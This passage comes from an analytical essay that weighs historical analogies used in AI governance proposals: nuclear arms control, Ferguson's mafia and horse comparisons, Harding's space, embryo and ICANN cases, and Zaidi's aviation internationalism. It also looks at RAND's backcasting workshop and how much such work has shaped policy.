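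RAND's earlier report by Vermeer states more clearly when a precedent applies. A governance structure like the one for nuclear technology may suit AI that could do serious and widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that someone can monitor. The rules for genetic engineering may be a better model for AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain. An official can check each of these conditions, but the answers may change, since a system that only a large company can build today might later run on ordinary equipment.

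### Mafia families, horses and the atomic monopoly

Niall Ferguson used the early atomic age very differently in his Hoover paper of June 2026. In 16 pages he compares AI companies to mafia families, workers to horses, and America's lead in AI to its atomic monopoly from 1945 to 1949. He wants the companies to agree to stop releasing their most advanced models to the public, and the United States and China to negotiate arms control.

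Ferguson's mafia comparison draws on *The Godfather* as much as on the historical record. He likens the leading American AI companies to five families fighting over the drug trade with no regulator able to stop them. The comparison makes the rivalry vivid, but it is a poor precedent for the pact he recommends among the companies. The families already had something like that pact in the "Commission", through which they tried to settle their disputes. By his own account, the mafia wars went on until trials broke up the Commission in the mid-1980s, so prosecutors did more to end the fighting than the families' agreement had.

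Ferguson takes the comparison with horses from the historian Matthew Lowenstein. Britain had about 1.3 million horses in 1811 and 3.3 million in 1911, but by 1965 only 21,000 still worked on its farms. The number of American farm horses fell from roughly 20 million to 1.6 million by 1974. Ferguson writes that the steam engine and then the internal combustion engine made the horse obsolete, and he finds it "quite plausible" that he is in the same position as a horse in the middle of the twentieth century.

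His figures don't support the part about steam. The number of British horses more than doubled during the century of the steam engine, partly because, as Edgerton found, the railways gave horses more work. The number collapsed when cars, lorries and tractors arrived. The precedent therefore doesn't show whether AI is more likely to give workers more to do, as the railways did for horses, or to replace them, as tractors did.

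Ferguson's most important precedent is the atomic monopoly. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos, a model that could find serious flaws in widely used software. Ferguson compares the months before others caught up to the four years when only the United States had the bomb, though he admits the analogy is imperfect. He fears that China, feeling exposed, might try to take control of Taiwan and its chip factories, perhaps starting with a step as small as collecting customs duties on the island's imports.

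There is some support for this fear in the 1940s, though not in the way he uses the period. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, while the United States still had its atomic monopoly, and lifted the blockade eleven months later without fighting the Americans. A weaker power may therefore take large risks that stop short of war.

Ferguson's argument for arms control is harder to defend. He says that Washington and Moscow reached no such agreements until the 1970s because the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up. Yet he argues that China needs to negotiate now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to an American attack. Stalin was also behind and vulnerable. Zaidi and Dafoe describe generals and newspaper columnists who favoured a preventive war in the late 1940s, and Stalin responded by building a bomb. Ferguson answers that Truman showed restraint and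 that the present American government shows much less. His case then depends on how Beijing judges that government, which he cannot learn from the Cold War. Boudreaux and colleagues expect agreement only after both sides feel vulnerable, which is a more natural conclusion from the same history.

Ferguson credits the idea of AI arms control to Henry Kissinger, who promoted it in the last months of his life. In October 2023 Kissinger and Graham Allison published "The Path to AI Arms Control" in *Foreign Affairs*. Their main precedent was the restraint that the United States and the Soviet Union learned over decades of nuclear rivalry, though they acknowledged that AI differs from nuclear weapons in important ways. They wanted the United States and China to start talking early.

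The record supports part of this argument. The superpowers set up a hotline in 1963 and limited some of their missiles in 1972 while remaining enemies, so rivals can make useful agreements without trusting each other. The record gives much less support to the hope of acting early. The early attempt, the Baruch Plan, failed. The hotline came a year after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and the missile limits came 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test.

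### Three successes and two failures

Verity Harding looked for precedents that had turned out better. She was head of policy at Google DeepMind and now runs a project on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge. In *AI Needs You* (2024) she argues from three cases that democratic societies can steer a new technology:

- During the space race, three American presidents balanced military aims with international cooperation, and the result was the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.
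- After the birth in 1978 of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, Britain licensed research on human embryos and banned it beyond the fourteenth day.
- Engineers, officials and businesses created ICANN, the body that manages internet addresses, through what Harding calls "unglamorous efforts by normal people in meeting rooms".

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, reviewed her book together with Zaidi's in *Silicon Sovereigns*. He finds these "curious examples" because private interests now drive space exploration, reproductive rights bitterly divide Americans, and the openness of the internet has made surveillance easier. In part, he is judging decisions by what happened decades later. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, bans nuclear weapons from orbit, and no country is known to have put one there, even with private interests driving space exploration.

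Chesterman's other objections are stronger. Harding wants ordinary citizens to take part, but she gives much of the credit to leaders: Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson for space, Margaret Thatcher and Baroness Warnock for embryo research, and Al Gore for the internet. Her evidence therefore shows the value of able politicians more than the value of public participation. Chesterman also points out that fertility treatment has an unusually clear purpose, which made limits easier to agree on, and that ICANN deals with a very narrow set of disputes.

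The embryo rule is still her best example. An embryo doesn't change abruptly on the fourteenth day, so people had to choose a limit and persuade others to respect it, much as diplomats did with nuclear fuel. It also took time, as Parliament passed the law in 1990, twelve years after the birth of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF.

Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism* (2021) covers two failures. The earlier one concerned aircraft. In the 1920s and 1930s, many Europeans feared that bombers would destroy their cities. Around the time of the 1932 Geneva disarmament conference, British and American internationalists proposed that countries hand their bombers and large airliners to the League of Nations and keep only light aircraft. The League would run an airline and use its own air force to enforce international law. The idea survived the Second World War and is partly reflected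 in Article 45 of the United Nations Charter, but the UN never acquired an air force.

Zaidi and Dafoe call aviation the next best analogy after the Baruch Plan. But the two cases are too closely connected to count as independent observations, since the internationalists campaigned over aeroplanes before they turned to atomic energy. Zaidi is much more cautious than Harding about the present. According to Chesterman, Zaidi's book mentions AI in only one sentence, on the last page.

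Together, the two books suggest a possible reason why some attempts succeed. In Harding's cases, governments had to give up little that they already relied on. Neither superpower had come to depend on nuclear weapons in orbit, and Britain was regulating its own laboratories. Zaidi's internationalists, by contrast, asked governments to hand over their most powerful weapons. Chesterman notes that something of both schemes survived in the more modest international oversight of civil aviation and nuclear energy. Five cases chosen by two authors for different purposes cannot establish the pattern, but a negotiator on AI could still ask what a proposal would require each government to give up that it already has.

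### A workshop on the year 2045

RAND and the Long Run Institute tried a more practical way of using history. In June 2024 they brought twelve business leaders, policymakers and technologists to a workshop in Washington. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes the workshop. Two of its four authors, Laurence Mussio and Michael Aldous, are business historians. According to *New Report*, a notice from SIERC, which Mussio heads, RAND published the proceedings in April 2025 after a two-year collaboration.

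The workshop combined history with backcasting, in which people imagine a future they would like and work backwards to the steps that could lead there. The organisers offered two versions of 2045. In "Rising Choir", an AI tool supports local production and direct democracy from the village to the world. In "The Singularis", people who have enhanced themselves with AI live in harmony with people who have not. The organisers also gave participants three case studies from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, on machines that replaced workers, on electricity and economic growth, and on monopolies.

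Backcasting is somewhat like Whig history, but it works back from a future people want instead of from the present. Both can easily leave out developments that could lead to other outcomes. This is less of a fault in a plan than in a history, since a plan is supposed to aim at a particular outcome. The case studies could still help participants remember that electricity and the great trusts had effects few people had planned.

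The discussion produced sensible but very general ideas about balancing innovation with the public good, the danger of monopoly in AI, more flexible regulation and international cooperation. Participants could have reached all of these without reading about the nineteenth century. One case study was about monopoly, so the history may have prompted that part of the discussion, but people who work on AI often worry about monopoly anyway.

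Lempert and colleagues conclude that history can expand participants' imagination and keep the discussion realistic. Both effects are plausible, but the evidence is the organisers' own impression of one meeting, which they describe as a pilot. They suggest several changes, including having participants write their own scenarios and putting more data in the scenarios.

### From publication to policy

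Few of these works have left a visible trace outside the research literature. The *Financial Times* discussed *International Control of Powerful Technology* in an opinion piece, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's web page for the study. That shows that a journalist found the study interesting, but not that it changed any official's mind. Such ideas may spread further through people than through papers. Dafoe went on to work on AI governance at Google DeepMind, but that doesn't show whether any of the nine lessons has affected a decision.

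The timing of the Kissinger and Allison essay looks more impressive, but it doesn't show that the essay made a difference. Kissinger met Xi Jinping in Beijing in July 2023. A month after the essay appeared, Joe Biden and Xi agreed at a summit to hold official talks on AI, and their governments met in Geneva in May 2024. However, both governments had plenty of their own reasons to discuss AI, and officials were already preparing for the summit when the essay came out. Showing that the essay influenced the decision would require a memo or a participant's account that connects the two.

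The nuclear analogy won the support of the UN secretary-general, who in June 2023 backed the idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in 2024, does not mention such an agency. It asks the secretary-general to propose an office that would coordinate the UN's work on AI using existing resources. Chesterman sees no political appetite for anything as elaborate as the nuclear agency. His view is credible because he had argued for an international AI agency himself, and he discloses that he was the principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI.

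The clearest link between a historical argument and a law is in California. In September 2025 Governor Newsom signed an act that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The act followed recommendations from the working group that had written about the early internet. However, the three academics who led the group were not historians, and its proposals did not depend on its doubtful account of the 1970s. The act is good evidence that lawmakers listened to the group, but it only weakly suggests that the history persuaded them.

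None of these works compares advice from a team that included a historian with advice from a team without one. Lempert and colleagues recommend designing future workshops to measure what history adds, which would be a step in that direction. Organisers could give the case studies to a randomly chosen half of the groups and ask outside readers to rate every group's proposals without knowing which groups had read the case studies. This would measure the value of the case studies more than that of historians, because a historian in the room can also object when someone misreads a case.
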